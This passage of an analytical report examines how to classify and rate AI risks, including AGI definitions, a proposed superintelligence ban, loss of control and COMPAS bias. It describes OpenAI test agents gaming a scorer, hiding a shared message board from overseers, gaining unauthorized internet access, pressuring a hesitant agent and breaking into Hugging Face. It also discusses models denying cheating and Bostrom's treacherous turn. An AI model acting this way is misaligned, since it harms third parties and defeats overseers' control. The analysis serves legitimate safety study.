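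Harm can also happen before a product has any customers, so a list of customers' uses would leave it out. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test in July 2026. The AI Act generally doesn't apply to research, testing or development before a system goes on the market. Testing in real-world conditions is an exception, but it isn't obvious whether a supposedly isolated test counts if its effects reach another company.

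Defenders can reply that running an agent inside a laboratory is also a use. A reviewer can rate it by the systems the agent can reach, the actions it may take without approval and the people it could affect. The same approach works for the manager. Ranking applicants requires access to their files, so the company could require a review before any agent gets that access, whatever its task. This would rate permissions instead of declared purposes, much as ExxonMobil's framework does for its own agents.

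Rating the use of a system is a good answer to the problem of changing uses. It is less convincing for harm inside a developer, because it assumes that the limits of the deployment will hold. A spam filter can't give itself access to a bank, but a model skilled at finding software flaws might break through the barriers around it and so change its own setting. Reviewers therefore need to know what a model can do, which a rating by use alone doesn't show, before they decide which settings are safe.

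### The five systems by use

The table applies the EU's categories as if each system were on sale there. The last column gives the separate classification for models.

| System | Use | Category by use | Class of model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | Predicting protein structures for research | Minimal, or outside the law | Not general-purpose |
| COMPAS | Informing bail and sentencing decisions | High-risk | Not general-purpose |
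| Knight Capital's program | Trading shares | Minimal, or outside the law | Not general-purpose |
| GPT-3 | Varies | Depends on the use | General-purpose, below the threshold |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Varies | Depends on the use | General-purpose, almost certainly with systemic risk |

COMPAS is at the bottom of the company frameworks but in the law's high-risk category. The Commission lists tools that estimate reoffending for criminal courts as high-risk and rules out an exemption because they profile people. This classification doesn't depend on how accurate COMPAS is or how little else it can do. The law prohibits predicting crime solely from a person's profile or personality, but the Commission treats tools for people already detained or convicted differently because they also use verifiable facts about a crime. From December 2027, a provider of such a tool would have to examine its data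 for bias.

AlphaFold ranks low because predicting protein structures isn't a listed use, and the law exempts systems developed and used only for scientific research. But a company that built it into a medical device could move it into the high-risk category without changing the program.

Knight Capital's program also ranks low despite the firm's losses, because Annex III covers credit scores and the pricing of life and health insurance, but not share trading. A program that follows fixed rules may not meet the AI Act's definition of AI, which requires a system to infer how to produce its outputs. The low rating means only that the Act leaves this danger to other rules, such as the EU financial law that requires trading firms to be able to cancel an algorithm's outstanding orders immediately.

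Under this view, GPT-3 is rated only by how it is used. Using it to translate restaurant menus would carry few duties, while using it to judge job applications would carry many. The duties for using Fable 5.2 would also depend on the use, but its provider would have duties even if every customer used it only for menus. The EU threshold for these provider duties covered all the leading models in mid-2025, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), and Fable 5.2 is more capable than any of those models.

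## Whether clear lines separate narrow, general and superintelligent AI

A regulator can apply the EU's rules to Fable 5.2 without deciding whether it is narrow, general or superintelligent, but anyone filling in the three-row table has to decide, because a system's row determines its ratings. However, published definitions draw the lines between types in different places, and current models' abilities are so uneven that one model can seem to belong to two types.

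### One system under several definitions

Most definitions of AGI are based on whether a system matches human ability. The Singapore Consensus requires a system to do most cognitive work as well as humans. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organization RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) require it to do most economically valuable work at or above human level.

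Definitions of ASI usually require more than human-level ability, but they differ on how much more. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which includes a draft treaty, uses the term for AI smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) use it for a system more capable than large organizations of people.

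US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar set a much lower bar when they announced a ban on superintelligence on September 3, 2026. Their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined it as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks. The bill they introduced later that month was narrower. It covers systems that beat human performance in most domains or tasks, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). Both versions also cover any system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

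The table below applies these definitions to three imaginary systems. All three are highly autonomous, and none could disempower humanity.

| Definition | Matches professionals at 80% of cognitive tasks, beats them at none | Beats everyone at 80% of tasks, fails at the rest | Beats every individual at every task, but not a large organization |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI, Singapore Consensus | AGI | AGI | AGI |
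| ASI, sponsors' summary | ASI | ASI | ASI |
| ASI, bill as introduced | Not ASI | ASI | ASI |
| ASI, *An International Agreement* | Not ASI | Not ASI | ASI |
| ASI, Genewein and colleagues | Not ASI | Not ASI | Not ASI |

The first system counts as AGI under the Singapore Consensus and as superintelligent under the sponsors' summary, though it is no better than a professional at anything. Two Senate bills from 2025 overlap in a similar way. One, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50, defines AGI as AI with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks. The other, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, uses almost the same threshold for superintelligence but adds long periods of autonomous operation and possible self-modification.

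The overlap could affect real models. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on the day Sanders and Casar announced their ban, and its president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*. If Brockman was right, Astra may also have been superintelligent under the summary, which requires a system only to match people. Sanders used a stricter meaning that day, describing superintelligence as "an artificial mind smarter than any human".

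Even a definition that seems plain can leave important choices unstated. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* asks which humans, tasks and conditions the phrase "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" refers to. Fable 5.2 can write software and formal proofs that most adults couldn't begin, so it compares well with an average adult on a list of technical tasks. It compares less well with people who do each job for a living, as Epoch AI found when it tried the model on its own staff's work.

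These choices also affect forecasts. Sarma and colleagues discuss a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Some of that 69-year gap is the time people would need to put the machines to use. Asking about the same milestone in different ways can also shift the answers by 10 to 15 years. But Sarma and colleagues find that experts often disagree even when they share a definition and the same data, so a standard definition would resolve only some of the disagreement.

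### The proposed ban and the models it would reach

Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI for what tomorrow’s AI* (2026) argues that Sanders' bill would outlaw AI that companies already use. It objects to the bill's list of six "precursor" traits that could lead to superintelligence. The bill would ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of these traits.

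The first trait is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. People could argue over whether METR's estimate for Anthropic, a rough doubling of the pace of progress, counts as "greatly", but Reason points out that "automate" has no such qualifier. The sponsors stated in their press release that today's models can automate research to build smarter AI, and that they can get around restrictions to hack into computers, which is another listed trait. If that description is accurate, the leading models would be illegal even if they are far from superintelligence.

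Sanders and Casar might accept much of this. They want an immediate pause on advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has its staff and rules in place. The bill's official summary defines advanced AI as systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, the threshold at which EU law presumes systemic risk. Casar told reporters that the bill wouldn't pause all AI, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

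The list of traits could have odder effects on narrow systems. Roll Call reports that it includes the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Read literally, that trait could cover the drug-discovery program that proposed 40,000 toxic molecules in 2022. The program had no prospect of becoming superintelligent, so on that reading a ban on superintelligence would in practice ban certain dangerous capabilities in any type of AI.

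The sponsors have mostly defended the ban itself and said less about how broadly they define its target. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence and Temporarily Pause* cites the OpenAI agents that slipped their restrictions in July, which the company took nearly two weeks to discover. It also says that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic each promised to stop or delay development if a model's capabilities exceeded its safeguards, but have done nothing meaningful to honour those promises.

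Both complaints support a broad definition. A ban on superintelligence has to work before anyone builds it, so inspectors need warning signs they can look for in weaker systems. If a developer can overlook its own agents' behaviour for two weeks, a line drawn exactly at superintelligence leaves no room for error. The sponsors' summary allows for this by including systems that someone could "easily" modify to reach the threshold.

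A wide margin also prohibits useful systems. Under the bill, violators could spend up to 20 years in prison, and Reason notes that the criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. An engineer could therefore be prosecuted for crossing a line that experts disagree about. ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) reports that several employees of AI companies have nevertheless endorsed the bill, but that it has little chance of passing the Republican-controlled Congress.

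### Intelligence as a continuum

Genewein and colleagues place machine intelligence on a continuum. It runs from human-level AGI through ASI to Universal AI, a theoretical agent that does as well as possible, on average, across every environment a computer could simulate. Marcus Hutter, who devised Universal AI, and Shane Legg are both among the report's authors. They had earlier used the idea to define a measure of intelligence, which in simplified form is:

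intelligence = sum over all environments of (2⁻ᴷ × expected score in that environment)

K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so simple environments count for more than complicated ones. The formula gives every agent a number, but no point on the scale marks where AGI or ASI begins. Nor can the formula place real models on that scale, because no general method can work out K for every environment.

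If a system must outperform a large organization to count as ASI, its type can also depend on how many copies its owner runs. Genewein and colleagues discuss four routes to ASI, one of which is a large collective of AIs. Suppose a model does office work as well as one person. A single copy is AGI at most, but 100,000 copies that cooperated well might outperform any company, without any copy becoming more intelligent. The model's row in the table depends on whether the table's author is rating one copy or all the copies its owner can run at once.

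The number of copies depends on cost. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. If that trend continues for six years, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $244,000 ($1 billion ÷ 4⁶). A collective that only a government could afford today might then become an ordinary business expense, without any improvement in the model.

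They are less certain about how quickly new abilities will appear. They multiply yearly gains from hardware (1.5 times), investment (2.5 times) and better algorithms (3 times) to get 11.25, which they round down to a tenfold yearly increase in effective computing power. Progress will be steady if each further step in ability needs ten times as much computing power as the last, but explosive if ability grows in proportion to computing power. They conclude that AI may bring a series of large changes, and that the arrival of AGI may not be the single dramatic break that many people imagine.

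### Uneven ability

Placing AI systems on a continuum requires giving each one a single position. This is hard with current models because they far surpass most people at some tasks and fail at others that people find easy.

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues tried to measure this unevenness in *A Definition of AGI* (2025), the source of the ten-domain scores that O'Neill and colleagues cite. They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The ten domains, each worth up to 10 points, come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, an account of human mental abilities that psychologists built from decades of test results.

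| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving stored knowledge | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5's classification depends on which of these scores is used. Its highest scores, full marks in two domains, would already make it AGI. Its average puts it 57% of the way there, and its lowest score, zero for storing new memories, puts it at 0%. If AGI meant passing most domains, a small change to the pass mark would also change the result. GPT-5 would fall short with a pass mark of 5 points, which it reached in five domains, but would qualify with 4 points, which it reached in eight.

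The total can hide a serious weakness. A system with full marks in nine domains and none for storing memories would score 90%, yet it couldn't learn a new job from one week to the next. In people, mental abilities tend to go together, so a few tests can give a fair idea of the rest, but GPT-5 had a perfect score in mathematics and a zero for memory. The paper covers only GPT-4 and GPT-5. Newer models would need fresh tests, and anyone scoring them would still have to choose between the best, average and worst scores.

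Whether to rate a model by its best, worst or average ability depends on the purpose of the rating. A reviewer checking whether a model could help design a weapon should look at its best relevant ability rather than the average, since one strength may be enough to make it dangerous. The average is also a poor guide for an employer who plans to leave a model unsupervised, who should look at its worst ability because a single blunder may cause harm.

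Reliability can also be uneven. A model might answer 97% of a set of easy questions correctly on a single try, but only 86% correctly every time when testers repeat each question and add close variants of it.

If the model's error rate stays at 3% throughout the repeats and variants, all its errors fall on the other 14% of questions, and it gets those wrong about 21% of the time (3 ÷ 14). A tester who asks each question once will therefore miss most of the questions that the model sometimes gets wrong.

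A weak ability can also undermine a strong one. GPT-5 scored full marks in mathematics but only 4 points for vision, and a model that misreads a diagram may reason carefully from the wrong facts.

### What different definitions measure

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* tests the claim that current generative AI is AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. It tests this claim against six families of definitions, using evidence from sources published in 2024 and 2025.

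| Family | What counts as the achievement | Is the claim right? |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Doing tasks well | Yes |
| Levels of capability, such as Google DeepMind's grid | Reaching a set level of both skill and breadth | No |
| Psychological profile, such as *A Definition of AGI* | Matching an adult across all the main mental abilities | No |
| Learning | Picking up new skills efficiently | No |
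| Economic | Replacing human labour | Undecided without evidence from workplaces |
| Deflationary | Nothing, because "AGI" has no measurable meaning | Refuses to give a yes or no |

The claim holds only under the most lenient family. It sounds stronger than it is because "a well-educated adult" suggests the demanding standard of the psychological profile, but "many cognitive tasks" means the claim can be true even if the model is weak in some subjects.

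The learning family comes from the AI researcher François Chollet, whose ARC-AGI puzzles test how well a system handles problems it hasn't seen before. The best entry in the 2025 competition solved 24% of a private set that people solve easily. Newer models may do better, and other answers in the table could change too. One person chose, grouped and scored the definitions, so independent scorers need to check the results. But the main finding doesn't depend on the exact scores. Better evidence that a model performs well can't show how efficiently it learns or how many workers it replaces, because those are different quantities.

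The same paper also recommends that governments ask who wrote a definition, who profits from it, who certifies that a system meets it and who may revise it. Those questions apply to Brockman's comment about Astra, since announcing AGI can raise a company's value. They also apply to lawmakers, who can widen a ban by changing "exceed" to "match or exceed".

### Vague borders and clear cases

Defenders of the three types can reply that most useful categories, such as day and night, have vague borders but clear cases. AlphaFold is clearly narrow, and a machine that outdid every large organization at every cognitive task would clearly be superintelligent. Glenn and others who want governments to prepare for superintelligence don't need to know exactly where it begins.

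Laws can also draw sharp lines across gradual changes. Many countries let people vote at 18, although their judgement doesn't suddenly improve at that age. A limit of 10²⁵ operations is similarly arbitrary, but a developer can know before training begins whether a model will exceed it.

This defence works well for the top and bottom rows but less well for the middle one. Vague borders do little harm only when few important cases are near them, and the models that governments most want to regulate are now close to most definitions of AGI. These models are also hard to classify because their abilities vary by task, whereas dusk falls between day and night on a single scale, brightness. Fable 5.2 is far ahead of most people at formal proof but behind an ordinary Epoch AI employee at office work, so a more precise threshold on either scale would still leave its type in dispute.

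A table's author can deal with this by rating Fable 5.2 twice, once as narrow and once as general. If a risk gets the same rating both times, the border doesn't matter for that risk. In the three-row table, the rating for loss of control goes from low to high, although the model is the same.

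## Whether loss of control begins only with superintelligence

The jump from low to high depends partly on what counts as losing control. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, an Apollo Research report, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) found no agreed definition. Some of the writers they reviewed tie loss of control to superintelligence, which would make it a risk only for the table's bottom row. The computer scientist Stuart Russell requires only a "sufficiently capable machine". A 2025 US Senate bill uses a still broader definition, which covers any AI system that operates beyond the scope its designers or operators intended.

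Two official definitions differ in a similar way. In the EU's Code of Practice, loss of control means that people can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The *International AI Safety Report* reserves the term for AI that operates outside anyone's control with "no clear path to regaining control". Stix and colleagues note that a model that cheats on a test arguably meets the first definition, because its user can't reliably direct it to do the task. So does a coding system that wiped a company's database after its user told it to change nothing. Neither case meets the second definition, since people easily regained control. Loss of control has arguably already begun under the EU's definition, but under the report's it remains a danger of future systems.

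### One system, every person, or for good

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*, the lawyer Matthew Scherer distinguishes a loss of local control, when the people legally responsible for a system can no longer control it, from a loss of general control, when nobody can. If a thief takes over a self-driving truck, its owner has lost local control, but the thief can still stop the truck. Scherer lists four possible causes of lost control: a malfunction, a security breach, a computer's ability to react faster than humans, and flawed programming. None of them requires superintelligence. He also notes that even a loss of general control might do little harm if the system's objectives matched the public's.

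Scherer's two terms don't cover how long the loss lasts. It may be impossible to stop a computer virus on the day it appears, yet a security company may have a fix a week later. Permanent loss is a further degree, and researchers often treat permanence separately. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 86 academic works and listed "control" and "irreversible change" as two of 13 risks.

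Stix and colleagues grade losses of control by severity and persistence. Severity covers how many people a loss affects and how badly. Persistence covers how hard it is to stop the system from doing more harm and to interrupt the harm already under way. They distinguish three degrees:

- Deviation causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
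- Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction.

The line between the first two is at about $1.4 billion of damage, a figure adapted from a US government assessment of national risks. To plot events of very different sizes on one graph, Stix and colleagues use a logarithmic scale:

score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(550 trillion)

An event that costs $550 trillion scores 100 on the scale, and the $1.4 billion line is at 62. The scale uses the same cost estimate for severity and persistence, so the graph can't distinguish an expensive accident that ends within an hour from a cheap one that nobody can end. It also leaves out human disempowerment because its cost is too uncertain to estimate, so a permanent takeover that left people alive has no clear place on the scale.

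### Knight Capital and the narrow row

Knight Capital's accident began when staff installed new code on seven of the firm's eight order-sending servers and missed the last one. According to the regulator's account, quoted in *SEC order explains Knight Capital systems failure*, new orders then switched on an old, defective function on the eighth server. The function split each customer's order into smaller ones but no longer tracked how many shares it had already traded, so it kept sending them.

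The US market regulator, the SEC, found that the program sent more than 4 million orders while trying to fill 212 from customers, or about 19,000 for each. In about 45 minutes, Knight traded more than 397 million shares and took on several billion dollars' worth that it didn't want. It eventually lost more than $460 million, or roughly $10 million for each minute of trading. AP reported that the firm's shares lost three quarters of their value in two days. Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) reports that the losses pushed the firm to the edge of bankruptcy.

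Knight had a chance to prevent this. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 automated emails that identified an error. The firm hadn't designed the emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set achievable goals and reliably achieve them. Control depends on a continuous loop in which people or machines sense what is happening, decide what to do and intervene. At Knight, the warning signs led to no decision, and once trading began the program worked much faster than the staff. The program needed no goals of its own and no understanding of what it was doing. Chin and colleagues conclude that people can lose control through AI far less capable than a superintelligence, and that this has long been possible.

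Whether control has been lost depends on whose control is meant and at what level. Knight lost control of its trading, and very nearly of its own survival, while most of the stock market carried on. The loss was brief and, in Scherer's terms, local. It scores about 59 on the Apollo scale, which makes it a deviation, though only three times the damage would have put it in the next category. The "low" rating in the narrow row is therefore reasonable for permanent or general loss of control, but wrong for brief, local loss.

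### The July 2026 break-in and the general row

The incident at Hugging Face involved far more capable systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company was testing how well several models could exploit flaws in software. The agents worked on isolated virtual computers with weaker safeguards than OpenAI's public products have. Most of the agents involved in the incident ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public. Neither model was superintelligent, and by the stricter definitions neither was AGI.

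METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to leave one another messages in a shared software store. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, divided up the work, and recruited others to run experiments that could ruin the recruits' own results. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Among the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack started, more than 90% took part. No person had told them to, and they recognized in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task.

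The agents seem to have acted mainly to pass a test. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks, or about 22%, had never been solved by any of its models, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the required answers without solving the tasks. But they expected an automated scorer to check how they had obtained the answers, so they looked for a way to fool it. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked, while OpenAI's account gives more weight to a search for solutions. OpenAI's scorer did not check how answers were obtained, and the attack did not raise the agents' scores.

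The loss of control lasted much longer than the attack:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent leaves the first note for other agents |
| May 26 | An agent gains internet access that OpenAI hadn't allowed |
| July 4–8 | Heavy use by agents crashes the software store; OpenAI rebuilds it, which wipes the messages; agents start a new board |
| July 11 | Agents break into Hugging Face's servers |
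| July 13 | Hugging Face locks them out |
| July 13–19 | Agents break further into OpenAI's own research systems |
| July 19 | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate |

OpenAI took 68 days to get from the first note to the alert that exposed the activity, although one of its teams had noticed some of it in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on others. As at Knight, the people in charge didn't intervene despite the warning signs.

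This was again a local loss of control. OpenAI wasn't directing its agents, but Hugging Face was still able to shut them out. Some agents reported to the board that their access had failed, then waited. That is mildly reassuring, but these agents were pursuing a test score, and fighting Hugging Face's staff would hardly have helped them get one.

METR's evidence has limits too. Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI, where they worked on seven questions they had agreed with the company and studied a period the company had chosen. They didn't examine the later break-in at OpenAI itself or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They also had to leave much of the reading to AI, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation.

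The table below compares the two incidents with a lesser case and a worse one. Both official definitions cover only general-purpose AI, so the entries for Knight use their wording without that limit.

| Case | EU Code of Practice | *International AI Safety Report* | Who lost control | Degree on the Apollo scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model cheats on one test | Arguably counts | Doesn't count | Its user | Deviation |
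| Knight Capital, 2012 | Counts | Doesn't count | The firm | Deviation |
| OpenAI's agents, 2026 | Counts | Doesn't count | OpenAI | Deviation or bounded, depending on total cost |
| A superintelligence takes power for good | Counts | Counts | Everyone | Strict if humanity dies out, otherwise unclear |

### Why less cheating need not mean less risk

The July incident grew out of cheating, but tests so far don't show that more capable models cheat more. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports results for five models that each did 475 runs of cybersecurity tasks. Claude Mythos Preview cheated least, in 7.8% of runs, and GPT-5.4 most, in 14.1%. According to CyberScoop, the UK institute's researchers found no link between a model's capability and its tendency to cheat, and think the tendency comes from how companies train their models.

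These rates count how often a model cheats, while risk also depends on what each instance can do:

expected harm per run = cheating rate × average harm when the model cheats

GPT-5.4 cheated about 1.8 times as often as Mythos Preview, so the two would be equally risky per run if Mythos Preview's average cheat did 1.8 times as much harm. The difference in harm could easily be much larger, and CyberScoop warns that newer models could learn more effective ways to cheat even if their rates stay the same. A weak model might cheat by deleting a failing test, which a programmer can restore in minutes. A model that can break into well-protected systems might attack another company, as OpenAI's agents did. Even if most of that model's cheats were trivial, a few very harmful ones would be enough to raise the average.

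Rates for single agents can also mislead when agents work together. In July, more than 50 agents joined the message board within a few hours of one agent's request for help. According to METR, about 20% of the agents on the board were taking part in the attack when one of them showed that it could read files on a Hugging Face server, and most of the others soon joined in. OpenAI lists agents adopting one another's goals as one of the patterns behind the incident. It describes one agent that paused because it saw that the attack was unauthorized. Another agent then set a six-minute deadline and told it to go ahead.

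Even a very low rate of cheating could start this process. If each of 200 agents independently had a 1% chance of cheating, the chance that at least one would cheat would be 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. How far the cheating spread would depend on the model and on what the agents could see of one another's work.

Asking the models afterwards whether they cheated is little help. AISI, the UK institute behind the cybersecurity tests, found that they didn't consistently admit to cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. Sometimes they may have misunderstood the rules.

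### The argument that superintelligence is different in kind

After both incidents, people found the fault, cut off access and changed their procedures. Those who think superintelligence is a special case argue that this kind of recovery would stop working. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) contains the best-known version of the argument.

The argument starts from the idea that a system can understand people's wishes without sharing them. Bostrom writes that an AI "could know exactly what we meant" and still be indifferent to it. Greater intelligence would therefore not correct a badly chosen goal. A system with almost any goal also has a reason to avoid being switched off or altered, because either would usually stop it from achieving that goal. A weak system that resisted would give itself away, and its developers would retrain it. A system that planned well enough would see this and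 cooperate until resistance was likely to succeed. Bostrom calls this switch from cooperation to resistance a treacherous turn.

If Bostrom is right, people may get only one try at controlling the hardest case, as Yampolskiy warned. A superintelligence that hid its aims would cause no small accidents to learn from, and its first visible failure might be irreversible. Good behaviour in tests, including low cheating rates, would be weak evidence of safety because, by Bostrom's argument, safe and dangerous systems would both behave well.

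Chin and colleagues' framework helps explain why planning ability matters so much. They argue that whoever is in control must have enough different responses to deal with whatever gets in the way, a condition from cybernetics called requisite variety. Knight's staff had few problems to deal with because the program repeated a single mistake. A superintelligence might find more ways around its overseers than they could prepare for, and might change its approach whenever they changed theirs.

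Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, explains in the essay *What failure looks like* (2019) how training could produce such a system. Training rewards models for results that people can measure, which may differ from what people want. It could also favour models that seek influence, because they would behave well to gain it for as long as they needed people's approval. On this account, the July agents already had the dangerous tendency and lacked only the ability to make their gains last.

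### The sceptics' reply

Sceptics can accept every fact about the July incident and draw the opposite conclusion. OpenAI had weakened the safeguards, set tasks that may have had no solution, and failed to pass on its own staff's warnings. These are ordinary mistakes, and they can be fixed without unusual measures. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) states that the safeguards on its public products would have detected the activity as unsafe. If so, the company already had a suitable defence and didn't use it where it was needed.

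The agents were also less formidable than one might expect from their number. OpenAI describes them getting in one another's way and ignoring requests to pause. They spent days trying to fool a check that didn't exist. More capable agents would presumably waste less effort, but the sceptics argue that a takeover requires more than intelligence. A system also needs computers, money and access, and people can withhold these even from a system they don't understand. Narayanan and Kapoor, who regard AI as a normal technology, therefore trust limits on access more than they trust a model's goals.

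Sceptics also doubt that overseers would have to match a superintelligence by themselves, since overseers could use other AI systems to watch it, and those systems would improve too. METR's experience is some evidence against this. Its AI analysts often adopted the viewpoint of the agents whose records they were reading, and one failed to make clear that a deceptive act was deceptive. METR found no sign that the analysts lied, but wasn't confident that it would have noticed.

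The sceptics' case is weakest in relying on people to keep tight limits on access, since companies have strong reasons to loosen them when agents with more access can do more useful work. Their opponents' weakest step is to infer that an AI better at planning than people could defeat every precaution. A chess program that can beat any human can still lose if it starts with too few pieces. Nobody knows how large an advantage in intelligence would make up for a given lack of access.

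### What evidence would separate the two views

The most useful evidence would compare how hard it is to regain control of stronger and weaker systems that have the same access. If the sceptics are right, people should recover control about as quickly from either, whereas if superintelligence is different in kind, recovery should become much harder at some point as systems get stronger. The two incidents can't settle this. Knight's program ran for about 45 minutes and OpenAI's agents for weeks, but the agents had different access, and OpenAI didn't notice what they were doing, while Knight's losses were visible.

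There is some evidence on whether agents can survive an attempt to shut them down. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* summarizes a METR study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. METR judged that agents could plausibly start small operations without permission, but couldn't make them highly robust against people actively trying to end them. If a later study found that agents could do this, it would be a much clearer warning than a rise in cheating.

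Developers could also run drills in which they cut off an agent's access without notice and record whether it stops, hides or tries to get back in. If a model would resist in 1% of such cases, the chance of seeing no resistance in 300 drills is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so 300 drills without resistance would be fairly good evidence that the true rate is below 1%. But this calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way in a drill as in a real emergency. Some current models can already tell when they are being tested, and a system capable of a treacherous turn would have a strong incentive to pass. More drills would add little evidence about such a system. Developers would need evidence that doesn't depend on the system revealing its intentions, such as a reliable reading of its plans from its internal workings.

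## Whether prejudice fades as AI becomes more capable

The table rates the risk of prejudice as "high" for narrow AI, "medium to high" for general AI and "uncertain" for superintelligence. These ratings make sense only for prejudice that results from mistakes a more capable system would stop making. Better systems may correct prejudice that comes from having too little data about a group. Other prejudice arises because standards of fairness conflict, and greater capability alone can't resolve that conflict. Models also learn attitudes from the text that people write, and these may become harder to detect as models improve.

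### Gaps and errors in the data

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), which combines 74 published lists and classifications of AI risks, separates unfair discrimination from unequal performance, where a system works less well for some groups. Unequal performance can arise when a system has too few examples from one group. Suppose a treatment fails 20% of the time in two groups of patients, and a hospital has records for 10,000 people in one group but only 100 in the other. The typical chance error in an estimated failure rate is √(0.2 × 0.8 ÷ number of patients), or 0.4 percentage points for the large group and 4 points for the small one. Adding 9,900 records for the small group would reduce its error to 0.4 points as well.

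Larger models can also narrow such gaps. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) found in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* that larger language models were better than smaller ones at processing African American English, a dialect that many Black Americans speak.

More data doesn't help if the records are consistently wrong in one direction. Tools like COMPAS are meant to predict new crimes, but the data usually record new arrests. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) cites FBI figures that police solved only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If 40% of people in each of two groups reoffended, but police caught half the reoffenders in one group and a quarter in the other, the recorded rates would be 20% and 10%. A more powerful program trained on those records would learn the false difference more exactly,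 unless someone realized that arrests were a poor measure of crime.

### The COMPAS dispute

In 2016 the news organization ProPublica accused COMPAS of bias against Black defendants. It had obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, for 2013 and 2014, and checked public records for new arrests over the next two years. COMPAS calls scores from 1 to 4 low, so ProPublica counted 5 and above as higher risk. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives these results:

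| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Low score, no new arrest | 990 | 1,139 |
| Higher score, no new arrest | 805 | 349 |
| Low score, new arrest | 532 | 461 |
| Higher score, new arrest | 1,369 | 505 |

Among defendants who were not arrested again, COMPAS had given a higher score to 45% of Black people (805 of 1,795) and 23% of White people (349 of 1,488). It made the opposite mistake more often with White defendants. Among defendants who were arrested again, it had given a low score to 48% of White people and 28% of Black people.

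Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, used the same data to defend it. Among people with a higher score, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of White defendants were arrested again. A higher score therefore meant about the same likelihood of a new arrest for both groups, so a judge had no statistical reason to discount it for either. In *Response to ProPublica*, published under its later name, equivant, the company "unequivocally rejects" the finding of racial bias.

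Neither side's case depends on a simple error. In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, Barenstein (2019) found that ProPublica had processed dates incorrectly, which raised the overall rate of new arrests from 36.2% to 45.1%. But correcting this made little difference to the error rates that ProPublica had complained about. Defendants' records don't fully explain the gap between Black and White defendants either. Chouldechova found that among people with no new arrest, the odds of a higher score were 2.6 times as great for Black defendants as for White ones, and still 1.72 times as great after she adjusted for age, sex, previous offences and the seriousness of the charge.

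### Why a better score wouldn't end the dispute

ProPublica and Northpointe were measuring different things, and Chouldechova showed how a single equation connects them. It uses four quantities, each measured within one group:

- p, the base rate, is the share of people who reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people with a high-risk label who reoffend.
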